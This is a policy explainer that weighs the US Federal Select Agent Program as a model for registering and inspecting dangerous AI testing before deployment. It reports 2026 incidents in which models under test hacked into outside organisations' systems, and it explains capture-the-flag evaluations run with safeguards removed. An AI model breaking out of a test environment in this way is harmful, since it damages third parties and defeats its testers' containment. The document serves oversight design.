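# Could facility registration and inspection govern dangerous AI testing before deployment?

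## What is being proposed, and why compare AI testing with pathogen laboratories?

Under facility registration and inspection, a government keeps a list of the places where hazardous work happens, sets conditions on that work and sends officials to check compliance. The US health and agriculture departments jointly regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in this way, through the Federal Select Agent Program.

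The case for doing something similar with artificial intelligence became concrete in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a rival developer, then found that its own models had got into the systems of three other organisations during tests. The harm came from testing rather than from a customer's use of a product, so rules that take effect only when a company releases a model would have come too late. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, therefore wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well.

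Several different proposals quickly followed. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) ask for mandatory, independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, whether to the public or to their own staff. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan includes mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, as reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, is the closest to the pathogen model. It would have federal agencies sort AI into hazard levels, based partly on laboratory biosafety levels, and would place federal examiners inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models. *Catching Bugs*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),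 drew lessons for AI from the select agent programme itself.

There is a tension in this list. If a test can do damage, a law that requires more tests creates more occasions for damage, unless it also sets rules for how and where people run them. A facility regime would provide those rules.

### How developers test a model before release

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. The finished model takes in text and produces text, but developers also connect models to tools. For example, if a model is connected to a computer's command line, the computer executes the model's command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. This can continue for hours without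 human involvement. The industry calls a model working this way an agent, a term unrelated to the "agent" in "select agent".

Pre-deployment tests are those that a developer or its contractor runs on a model before its release. Many are innocuous, but dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems. Hacking evaluations often take the form of a capture-the-flag exercise, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a secret piece of information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. Anthropic started with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder tests of whether a model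 can discover previously unknown software flaws. The tests run in a test environment, a group of computers that in most cases should have no connection to the internet.

Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards. A commercially available model comes with monitoring and with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for misuse. Anthropic runs its capability evaluations without these to measure what the underlying model can do, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives much the same reason for the reduced safeguards in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Users find ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without any, so a developer that tested only the protected product would learn how well the safeguards worked but little about what the model could do without them. Some tests go further and use "helpful-only" versions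 of a model, which lack the usual safety training. Preventing harm during these tests therefore depends mostly on containing the test environment. Anthropic says such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Developers run many of these tests themselves, but they also use third-party evaluators. Irregular, a security firm, supplied test environments to Anthropic. Apollo Research does safety testing for a number of AI companies, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Governments are also involved. Britain has an AI Security Institute that tests models, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. A single test may therefore involve one company's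 model, another's test environment and a third's machines, so inspectors would have to decide which of these to treat as the site.

### Select agents, biosafety levels and four regulatory tools

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US federal list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Examples in the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. A registered entity is an organisation with federal permission to possess, use or transfer specific select agents in specific rooms.

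The four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, describe the precautions a laboratory takes. At BSL-1, people work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At BSL-4, they wear sealed, air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets, because the microbes often kill and there may be no treatment. The select agent list identifies pathogens rather than precautions, and it does not correspond exactly to the levels. Laboratories grow the tuberculosis bacterium at BSL-3, for instance, although it is not a select agent. Proposals to give AI "biosafety levels" therefore borrow the grading of precautions but still need an equivalent of the list to determine which models the precautions apply to.

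People in this field also distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* defines biosafety as managing accidents, errors and other inadvertent harms, and contrasts it with measures against deliberate misuse. The select agent rules cover both. In these terms, the 2026 AI incidents look mostly like a biosafety problem, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, has published the view that they resemble industrial accidents more than ordinary cyberattacks.

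Four regulatory tools often get mixed up in these debates:

- **Registration** tells the government who is doing the work and where. In its pure form it refuses nobody.
- **Licensing** makes the work unlawful without permission, and the government can refuse that permission, attach conditions to it or take it away.
- **Inspection** sends someone to look at whether practice matches the conditions.
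- **Incident reporting** obliges the operator to tell the government when something has gone wrong. It works only for events that the operator has noticed.

Laws do not use terms such as "registration" and "licence" consistently. What the select agent programme calls registration is effectively a licence, because a new laboratory may not work with listed agents until the programme approves it, and the programme can suspend or revoke that approval. AI bills use the same terms for other things. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license the outside firms that check developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which leaves open whether the developers themselves need a licence.

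### From mail-order plague to the 2002 Acts

The United States developed its pathogen rules in stages. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered and received the bacterium that causes plague from the American Type Culture Collection, a large supplier of microbes in Maryland. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reports that a telephone operator at the supplier alerted the authorities, and police seized the freeze-dried culture before anyone could revive it. Harris later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and got 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

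His offence was the deception. According to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* (2013), the country then had no licensing, registration or safety requirements for people who transferred disease-causing organisms within its borders, and federal law did not require them to report transfers. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which told the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their movement. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) identifies this as the first attempt to regulate biological agents through a list. The transfer rule, which took effect in April 1997, was narrow. Morse, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, said of the draft, "So if it's not listed it's not covered." The rule also governed only shipping,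 so it did not cover a laboratory that already held anthrax and did not send it anywhere. University of Louisville's *Select Agents and Toxin* describes the early regulations as restricting transport but not possession.

In October 2001, someone sent four letters containing anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to *Bioterrorism*, a short official history by the Federal Select Agent Program. That same month, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain categories of people from possessing select agents. Two more Acts in June 2002 extended federal control from transfer to possession and use, gave the agriculture department powers to match those of the health department, and added security requirements to the existing safety ones. They also introduced the security risk assessment, an FBI records check that a person must pass before getting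 access. Regulations under these Acts began to apply in February 2003, and existing laboratories had until November to register.

In slides on its history, the Federal Select Agent Program (2023) describes oversight before 2003 as "more hands-off" and dates active inspection from that year. A list, a register and transfer rules were introduced after a fraudulent purchase. Background checks, control of possession and regular inspection were added after five deaths. Both events that prompted Congress to act were deliberate, and the programme's founders were chiefly concerned with thieves and terrorists, which matters when the programme is used as a model for preventing accidents.

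### Where the comparison may hold, and three tests for it

Three similarities make the comparison appealing. First, the work is concentrated in a limited number of organisations. The select agent programme had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* refers to "a handful of powerful developers". Second, the research is hazardous for the same reason that it is useful, since a vaccine researcher may need the live pathogen and an AI tester needs the model without its safeguards. Third, the pathogen or model can escape and harm people who had no part in the work.

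The differences are harder to weigh. A model is a file, and someone could copy it easily and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. This is partly true of pathogens too, since bacteria multiply and a thief could take a trace from a vial without changing the number of vials. An anthrax strain in a freezer stays much the same between inspections, whereas a developer may have a new version of its model every week, with abilities that nobody has yet measured. A registered entity's permission covers particular rooms, but an AI test can run on rented machines in a distant data centre and on different ones the next day. AI tests are also far more numerous. Anthropic had 141,006 runs to go through when it searched its records for incidents.

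Models can also escape differently from pathogens, because a model given an open-ended hacking task actively searches for a way out, which spores do not do. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that developers had long expected an incident of this kind and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. If she is right, inspectors do not yet have an equivalent of the biosafety manual. Anthropic is more hopeful in its account of its own cases, which it attributes to an open internet connection that nobody had checked, and suggests that some of the remedies may be simple. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, distrusts the whole framing and argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. This disagreement matters for inspection because a checklist can catch an open connection but may be of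 little use against a flaw that no one knew existed.

Three criteria determine whether a regime of this kind could work for AI testing, and a proposal may meet one but not another.

It has to be **feasible**, meaning that a regulator could do the job if everyone cooperated. Someone must be able to define what has to register, and inspectors must be able to examine something that distinguishes a well-contained test from a poorly contained one. Neither is guaranteed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework for AI depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors that do not yet exist.

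A registration scheme has to be **enforceable**, meaning it must work even when companies don't want to comply. A laboratory that wants anthrax has to get it from somewhere, and the rules give the government some control over suppliers. An AI company might try to avoid registering a test by calling it something else or running it in another country. Enforceability depends on whether the government would find out and whether it could then impose a penalty severe enough to deter companies.

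The regime's **benefits also have to outweigh its burdens**, compared with what other laws would achieve without it. The benefits are the harms it would prevent, including rare disasters that nobody can value with much confidence. The burdens include inspectors' salaries, companies' paperwork and delays to the tests themselves. A rule that slowed hacking tests so much that developers ran fewer of them would lead to fewer escapes but leave everyone knowing less about the models on sale.

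## How does the select agent programme register and control laboratories?

Suppose a state university wants to develop a plague vaccine and needs live cultures of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that Larry Wayne Harris ordered by post in 1995. It is now a select agent, so the university would break federal law by keeping even one vial for research without a certificate of registration.

Two agencies run the programme. CDC regulates agents that threaten human health, and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten animals and plants. Plague is only on the health department's list, so the university applies to CDC. A laboratory that wanted anthrax, which both departments regulate, could apply to either agency but not to both. At the end of 2024, CDC was the lead agency for 193 registered entities and APHIS for 37, according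 to the Federal Select Agent Program. The two agencies oversaw 50 of these jointly.

The 2024 figures are the latest full set available. In July 2026, CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* listed no annual report for 2025, only a summary of how quickly the programme had written up that year's inspections. The programme issued 88 per cent of the 164 final inspection reports in that summary within its target of 30 working days.

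### From application to certificate

The university describes its facility and planned research on the application form, and lists the agents it wants, the rooms it will use and everyone who will have access. Officials review the form, then visit the site to verify the information and confirm that the laboratory complies with the regulations. This first inspection takes place before any plague bacteria arrive. CDC can also ask to see the university's security, biosafety and incident response plans before it decides. The Federal Select Agent Program approved seven new registrations in 2024, one of them on an application from 2019.

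A registration certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts for at most three years, according to eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, the government's online text of the registration rule. The location can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, as long as one accountable person can carry out the required supervision there. A registered institution must follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, even if it holds none of that agent, so it has a reason not to list agents it only might want later.

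### The people: one accountable official and thousands of records checks

The accountable person is the responsible official, whom every registered entity has to appoint. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, has the agriculture department's version of the duties. The official must have authority to act for the institution and must be physically present there, so supervision by telephone or video is not enough. The official must also:

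- ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year, documents any deficiencies and corrects them;
- give staff the hotline numbers of two federal inspectors general, so that they can report concerns anonymously;
- review the laboratory's methods for killing pathogens every year, and investigate whenever one of them fails.

The official must tell the government immediately if they cannot explain such a failure or learn of it after the material has gone elsewhere.

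If the responsible official leaves, the university must notify the programme at once, and it may continue to hold or use plague bacteria only if it appoints a successor who has passed a security risk assessment. The programme approved 46 changes of responsible official in 2024, or one for every five registered entities.

Federal inspectors visit only occasionally, so much of the daily control depends on this one employee. An AI law could fairly easily create a similar role by making a named person at each company legally responsible for checking its test environments. Requiring that person to be physically present would be harder when tests run on rented machines.

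Everyone who will have access to the bacteria needs a security risk assessment, as does the responsible official. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person" under federal law. The programme then decides whether to grant access, and approval lasts three years. Private organisations also need assessments of themselves and the people who control them. For a company, the eCFR defines those people as anyone who owns at least half of it or manages its work with select agents. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from this institutional check, so the imaginary university needs assessments only for its responsible official and the people who will have access.

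The grounds for refusal are mostly facts that someone can look up. The Federal Select Agent Program refused access to 18 people in 2024:

| Ground for refusal | People refused in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Being in the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful use of controlled drugs | 3 |
| Being under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 1 |
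| An official finding of mental incapacity (in the statute's dated phrase, "adjudicated as a mental defective") | 1 |

The statute, section 175b of the federal criminal code, also bars fugitives, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces and anyone who acts for a terrorist organisation. It bars nationals of countries the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

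At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year, the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Four of those refused appealed, and none succeeded. The low refusal rate does not measure how much the check achieves, because people who expect to fail may never apply. The check is also limited to disqualifying facts and does not assess competence. A search of criminal records would not have revealed the open internet connection that Anthropic blamed for its 2026 incidents.

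### Extra rules for the most dangerous agents

Plague also belongs to Tier 1, the select agents that the programme considers most at risk of deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy. Others in the tier include anthrax, smallpox, Ebola virus, botulinum neurotoxins and foot-and-mouth disease virus. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities were allowed to work with Tier 1 agents.

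For Tier 1 agents, the FBI's check is only a minimum. The security section of the health department's regulations (Part 73 of Title 42) requires the university to make its own assessment of each person's suitability before granting access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. The laboratory needs at least three physical barriers between an intruder and the agent, and an intrusion alarm for any unoccupied registered space. Police or guards must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. The university must also run an occupational health programme for staff with access to these agents.

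Most of these measures, apart from the health programme, address theft and sabotage. The ranking also depends on how attractive an agent would be to an attacker, so an AI regime concerned mainly with models breaking out during tests would need a different ranking.

### Obtaining, tracking and giving up the agent

Even after it is registered, the university needs the programme's approval for each transfer of the bacteria. This closes the gap that Harris used, because a supplier no longer relies on what a customer writes on an order form. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024, though the laboratories later cancelled 47 of them. The recipient must always be registered, but the sender does not always have to be. In 75 of the approved transfers, the sender was unregistered because the material was coming from abroad (53 cases) or had been found in a diagnostic sample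 (22 cases).

Diagnostic samples are a problem for any licensing system because a hospital does not know it has plague bacteria until it tests the patient. The regulations therefore allow for accidental possession. A laboratory that identifies a select agent must notify the programme and, if unregistered, must register, transfer the sample to a registered entity or destroy it. The programme received 1,484 such notifications in 2024. Twelve of those sent to CDC concerned plague bacteria, nine from animals and three from people. AI developers could need a similar provision, since a company may discover a dangerous ability only by testing a model it had thought harmless.

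Once the cultures arrive, the university must keep an accurate inventory of its long-term storage. It also records its strains in the programme's online system, a national database of which laboratories hold which agents and who has access to them. If the university cannot account for a vial, it must report a loss, even if the vial is later found.

The university also needs approval before it changes anything on its registration. The programme reviewed and approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four per registered entity:

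| Subject of the amendment | Approved in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Changing an existing research objective | 551 |
| Adding a research objective | 126 |
| Removing a research objective | 117 |
| Changing a room or suite | 47 |
| Changing the responsible official | 46 |
| Everything else | 73 |

More than four-fifths of these amendments concerned the research, and only about one in twenty concerned rooms. The online system handles simpler updates, such as the removal of a departing employee, automatically. In practice, most changes involve what laboratories do inside their facilities, even though people describe the programme as regulation of facilities. That is encouraging for an AI version, where the building matters less. But the number of amendments is a concern, because AI models and tests change so often that requiring approval for each change would either delay the work or push companies to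 describe it so broadly that the approval meant little.

The programme inspects laboratories throughout the life of the registration, sometimes without notice. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024, of which 141 were mainly "verification" inspections, which concentrate on the parts of a registration with the highest risk of non-compliance and often follow up earlier findings. The university typically renews its certificate every three years, after a comprehensive review of all its registered laboratories and documents. The programme approved 21 renewals in 2024.

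If the vaccine project ends, the university can withdraw from the programme. It must first prove that it has destroyed all its select agents or transferred them to another registered entity, and inspectors may visit before approving the withdrawal. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew, including three in 2024. Equivalent proof seems hard to provide for AI, because a company that deleted a model could not easily show that no copy remained.

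### Experiments that need separate permission

A certificate does not cover everything that a scientist might want to do with the agent. eCFR's *Restricted experiments* identifies three types that need specific approval in advance:

- **Drug resistance.** A laboratory needs approval to give a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control.
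- **Highly lethal toxins.** Approval is also necessary for making artificial DNA with the genes for an extremely potent toxin. The threshold is a dose of less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight that kills half of the animals exposed to it. Only botulinum neurotoxin currently meets it.
- **Hybrid coronaviruses.** The remaining type combines the virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic with the one that causes COVID-19, in ways that transfer genes linked to severe disease.

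The rule covers possessing the products of the experiment as well as doing it, so a laboratory could not avoid it by having someone else do the work and send the product. The responsible official submits a request with the scientific details, and the government replies in writing with its decision. In its guidance on the coronavirus hybrids, the Federal Select Agent Program asks laboratories to submit this request separately from any amendment to their registration, and to amend the registration only after approval.

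The programme received two qualifying requests in 2024, both involving artificially produced versions of botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both. The category is narrow compared with the hundreds of research objectives that pass through the ordinary amendment process each year, though two cases are too few to show how strict the reviewers are. This narrowness may be the most useful part of the model for AI. A regulator could leave routine evaluations alone and require advance approval only for a short list of tests, such as an open-ended hacking exercise with the safeguards off.

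However, someone would have to keep that list current, and the pathogen lists change slowly. The government added the coronavirus hybrids only in November 2021, well into the pandemic. In the latest two-yearly review of select agents, the departments published proposals in January 2024 and final rules that December, which took effect in January 2025. A scientist can request an exemption for a weakened strain in the meantime, but the programme received only one new request in 2024 and denied it. Several generations of AI models might be released and replaced during a review that long.

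### What happens when a laboratory breaks the rules

The programme can respond to a violation in several ways, from supervised correction to prosecution. It can combine these responses, so a laboratory may face a suspension and a penalty investigation at the same time.

| Response | When the programme uses it | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Serious or recurrent failings without imminent danger | 1 new plan, 2 in total |
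| Suspension of all or part of a registration | Failings that endanger people, animals or plants | None |
| Revocation | The most serious cases, or repeated failure to comply | None |
| Referral for a civil penalty | Serious violations, such as knowingly giving false information | 1 |
| Notification to the FBI | Security problems, thefts, losses and possible crimes | 14 |

The corrective action plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one has only 30 days to fix its problems before it risks suspension or revocation. Laboratories that accept a plan get technical help and much more time. One of the two plans active in 2024 had begun in 2020.

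Other offices handle civil penalties. The health department's inspector general investigates and imposes them under the rules in CustomsMobile's *Civil money penalties*, while APHIS has its own investigators. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* sets the health department's current maximum at $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for an organisation. The agriculture department's limits, in eCFR's *Adjusted civil monetary penalties*, are each one dollar higher. These limits apply to each violation, so a laboratory with many violations could owe far more. Older summaries give $250,000 and $500,000, the amounts before adjustment for inflation. Since 2015, the programme has made between zero and seven referrals a year. The only one in 2024 went to the APHIS investigators and concerned inventory and records.

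The Division of Select Agents and Toxins' *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists criminal penalties of up to five years in prison, a fine or both. The programme notified the FBI 14 times in 2024, but not every notification involved a suspected crime. Nine concerned losses, which the programme must always report to the FBI, and the others included a trespasser who never entered a registered area and a suspected phishing email.

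The threat of losing its certificate probably deters most laboratories more than the threat of a fine. Without the certificate, the university would have to stop its plague research, even if it could easily pay the fine. The same threat would work on an AI company only if the law required a licence for the testing. If the law only required the company to register, the government would have to rely on fines, and a maximum fine designed for laboratories would not deter a company that spends billions on computing.

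A year without suspensions or revocations is hard to interpret. The Federal Select Agent Program cites the small number of compliance issues as evidence that most registered entities follow the rules. That may be right, and the threat of losing a certificate may be why they comply. But the number would also be small if inspectors overlooked violations or were reluctant to punish them.

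## What have the programme's inspections caught and missed?

The Federal Select Agent Program made 196 inspections in 2024, slightly less than one per registered entity. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes inspections that ranged from one day with one or two inspectors at simple laboratories to a couple of weeks with up to ten at large ones.

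The programme has six types of inspection:

| Type | When it happens | What inspectors review |
|---|---|---|
| New entity | A laboratory applies to register | All laboratory spaces and documents |
| Amendment assessment | A laboratory wants a change that needs a visit, such as an extra room | The proposed change, or the new space and its documents |
| Renewal | Typically every three years | All registered spaces and documents |
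| Verification | Between renewals, and sometimes before a laboratory withdraws | The parts of the registration most likely to have compliance problems |
| Maximum containment | A laboratory works at BSL-4 | The BSL-4 spaces and documents |
| Compliance | The programme has concerns about compliance | The registration, with a focus on those concerns |

One visit can serve several purposes. The programme aims to visit BSL-4 laboratories every year, and eight entities had such laboratories in 2024. In 2017, its policy was to inspect every laboratory for verification at least once between renewals, however good the laboratory's record.

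Inspectors can enter any registered laboratory without notice, and GAO reports that in February 2017 the programme decided to make all verification inspections unannounced. Inspectors work through checklists based on the regulations and standard biosafety guidance. They read the laboratory's plans, training records and inventories, look around the rooms, interview staff and count vials.

Inspectors report any departures from the rules, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* divides into low, moderate and serious. If a violation is an immediate threat or suggests that the laboratory needs systemic improvement, the programme sends an "immediate action observation" within ten working days. It sent two in 2025.

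### What inspectors found in 2014 and 2015

Bjork and Sosin (2017), in *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, analysed two years of CDC-led inspections. They sorted the findings into biosafety, security and "other", and gave each a risk level and a score for how severe it seemed. Their analysis of the first two categories covered 2,267 findings (1,153 biosafety and 1,114 security) from 296 inspections, an average of 7.7 per inspection.

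The most common biosafety findings concerned equipment and facilities (28 per cent), and the most common security findings concerned restrictions on access (33 per cent). Among the higher-risk findings, containment problems were the largest group for biosafety and inventory discrepancies the largest for security. Inspectors can see or count most of these things, such as whether a door locks or whether the number of vials in a freezer matches the inventory.

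Unannounced visits produced a larger share of serious findings:

| Share of findings in the upper risk levels | Announced visits | Unannounced visits |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 12% | 21% |
| Security | 7% | 18% |

Surprise may explain this, because a laboratory with notice can tidy its records and repair its equipment. But inspectors may also have chosen laboratories that already worried them for unannounced inspections. Bjork and Sosin suggest that more unannounced inspections may help, which seems reasonable under either explanation.

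Commercial entities had the highest median risk score per inspection, at 17, compared with 10 for universities and 8 for state and local government laboratories. BSL-4 inspections had a median biosafety score of 13, compared with 5 for other inspections, but a median security score of zero. BSL-4 laboratories have far more safety equipment that can fail an inspection, so their high biosafety score does not necessarily mean that they are careless.

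In this study, the programme was largely assessing its own work. According to CDC's *Characterization of regulatory departures identified during inspections*, the planned review involved ten people in CDC's clearance process, two journal reviewers and one reviewer from CDC's partner agency, APHIS. The bigger limitation is that a study of inspection findings cannot include anything the inspectors missed.

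Some evidence from outside the programme suggests that inspectors reliably notice when a laboratory skips a required task. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) asked 21 registered entities whether they had carried out their compulsory yearly self-inspections from 2013 to 2015. Eighteen said they had, and CDC had already cited the others in nearly all cases. HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) concluded that CDC was largely doing the inspections it had planned. Yet two of the programme's most embarrassing failures also came to light between 2013 and 2015.

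### Dangerous samples that people believed were safe

Both failures involved inactivation, in which laboratories use heat, chemicals or radiation to kill a pathogen while preserving the features researchers want to study. Laboratories can then work with the dead material under much lighter precautions, or send it to laboratories that are not permitted to hold the live pathogen.

In June 2014, CDC researchers treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, then moved the samples from a high-containment laboratory to a less protected one to test equipment for detecting pathogens. Some of the bacteria were still alive, and the mistake may have exposed up to 70 staff, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016). CDC investigated and concluded that the main cause was the lack of a written plan, approved by senior staff, to make sure the research design was appropriate and met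 safety requirements.

An inspection normally covers a laboratory's general biosafety plan, its rooms and its training records. An inspector could not have learned from these that this particular treatment left bacteria alive. The inspector might have noticed that the experiment had no approved plan, but only by asking about that experiment before it took place.

In May 2015, the Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for 12 years. The laboratory had irradiated the samples and believed the anthrax was dead. GAO counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world.

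An Army investigation found too little evidence to identify a single cause, but it did find that the irradiation equipment had malfunctioned several times. A researcher there described a turntable that did not turn, a broken motor and misplaced strips for measuring the radiation dose. The investigators also wrote that senior managers had "allowed a culture of complacency to flourish". Anthrax bacteria are especially hard to kill because they form spores, thick-walled resting cells that can survive treatments that kill other bacteria.

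A laboratory registered throughout those 12 years would have had several renewal inspections on a three-year cycle. An inspector who tested the irradiator might have found the broken turntable. But an inventory check would not have revealed the problem, because the live samples were recorded as dead. The requirement that the programme approve each transfer of a select agent did not help either, because a laboratory that thinks its material is harmless does not ask for approval to send it.

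In November 2016, the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres since 2011. The centre had believed it was using a much less dangerous form. GAO says the shipments were inadvertent and potentially put trainees at risk. Inspectors visiting the supplier could have checked its stock and shipping records, but they could not have learned from the paperwork alone what the customer thought it was buying. A training centre that did not know it had the toxic form would have had no reason to register, and the programme inspects only places that register or apply to.

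Agency officials told GAO that none of these three cases caused an infection, severe illness or death. That was partly luck. In China in 2004, two researchers caught SARS after exposure to virus samples that had not been fully inactivated. They passed it to others, and one person died.

The mistake was also familiar by the time it happened at CDC. GAO identified 21 incidents of incomplete inactivation in the United States between 2003 and 2015. Fifteen took place before 2014, and six of those involved anthrax. Flawed written procedures caused about a quarter of the 21 incidents. In 2010, for example, a researcher at a private laboratory borrowed another laboratory's chemical treatment for Eastern equine encephalitis virus, which kills about a third of the people who fall ill with it. He did not check that the treatment worked in his own laboratory, and sent out samples he wrongly thought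 were safe.

### Why inspectors did not test the procedures

The programme told GAO that it does not validate or verify laboratory procedures, because that is the laboratories' responsibility. Some experts GAO consulted thought this gap may have contributed to the releases of 2014 and 2015.

APHIS officials gave several reasons for the approach. They worried about drifting from the programme's original purpose, which was security. They did not want to dictate safety practices, because laboratories differ and each should be able to use those that suit it. They also said that checking a lock is much easier than judging whether people are carrying out a procedure safely.

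These reasons are understandable, but they led inspectors to spend much of their time on theft, the less likely danger. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2003, when reporting began, and 2017, while accidents kept happening. Many experts and laboratory representatives complained to GAO about the hours spent reading inventories and counting vials, since a count cannot reveal the theft of a trace amount. Some laboratories also described time-consuming checks that a nickname in one record, such as "Rob", matched a registered "Robert" in another.

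A more basic problem is that inspections can miss an error everyone shares, because inspectors compare what a laboratory does with what its plans and the regulations require. If the scientists, their managers and the officials who wrote the federal guidance all wrongly believe that a treatment kills anthrax, the laboratory can follow its plan perfectly and pass inspection. In 2016, GAO found gaps in the science of inactivation, little federal guidance on how to validate a method, and no consistent official definition of the term. Better inspectors could not have fully made up for these problems. Finding the error required testing treated samples under conditions in which any surviving anthrax would grow.

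The government responded by turning this hidden assumption into something an inspector could check. In January 2017, the departments added provisions on inactivation to the regulations (Federal Register, 2017), and they published detailed guidance that March. An inspector can now ask for evidence that a laboratory's method works, even if the inspector never tests it. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to try to break out of its own test environment and keep a record of the results. But the departments added the inactivation provisions only after the anthrax failures had shown what the rules needed to cover.

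### The inspection that shut down an Army laboratory

Inspectors are better at catching faults in equipment or in what people visibly do. In July 2019, CDC ordered the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its research on select agents. A flood the year before had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater, and the laboratory had switched to a chemical system. CDC's inspectors found that the new system was unreliable and that staff did not consistently follow containment procedures. The laboratory resumed some work that November and the rest the following spring.

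The Fort Detrick laboratory studies dangerous pathogens such as Ebola virus, and its work matters to national defence. In 2017, GAO named it as one of the few laboratories that voluntarily published information about their incidents. CDC nevertheless halted its select agent research for months. This is good evidence that the programme will act against an important government laboratory when inspectors find a serious problem, at least when the laboratory belongs to another department.

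### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

CDC and APHIS both run their own select agent laboratories. The Center for Public Integrity (2017), an investigative news organisation, reported a lawmaker's statement that CDC itself had the most violations of any laboratory operator. If anything, this shows that inspectors did write up CDC's faults, so it does not prove that the programme favoured CDC. But it also shows why people would want someone else to decide on the consequences.

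The agencies had tried to reduce the conflict. In 2003, CDC moved its half of the programme into an office with no registered laboratories. In 2012, the agencies agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 they agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all the agriculture department's laboratories. But GAO found that APHIS had since led at least three inspections of agriculture department laboratories, including one at an APHIS laboratory. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the change. CDC's inspectors also still joined inspections of CDC laboratories, because they knew more about human diseases than APHIS's did.

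Officials defended the arrangement by saying that it gave inspectors access to scientists who understood unfamiliar techniques and helped the programme respond quickly when the Dugway shipments came to light. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, by contrast, is an independent agency that does not share a parent agency with any of the pathogen laboratories it oversees. A government setting up an AI regulator would face the same choice between close access to expertise and independence if the government body with the most expertise also ran dangerous tests.

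The programme's enforcement record added to this concern. From 2003 to 2016, the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. Neither department had ever fined a federal laboratory. GAO found that the programme had referred various laboratories for investigation after inactivation failures, but had not referred two 2014 incidents at health department laboratories. The list of incidents shows that these were CDC's anthrax exposure and a December mix-up in which CDC scientists sent live Ebola samples out of a BSL-4 laboratory instead of inactivated ones.

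The programme had no consistent written criteria for referrals at the time. In its own 2015 review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* had already recommended scoring findings by severity and noted that the available penalties were hard to match to the range of problems inspectors found. The programme adopted written criteria in 2017 and more detailed procedures in 2018.

### Staffing and the present state of the reforms

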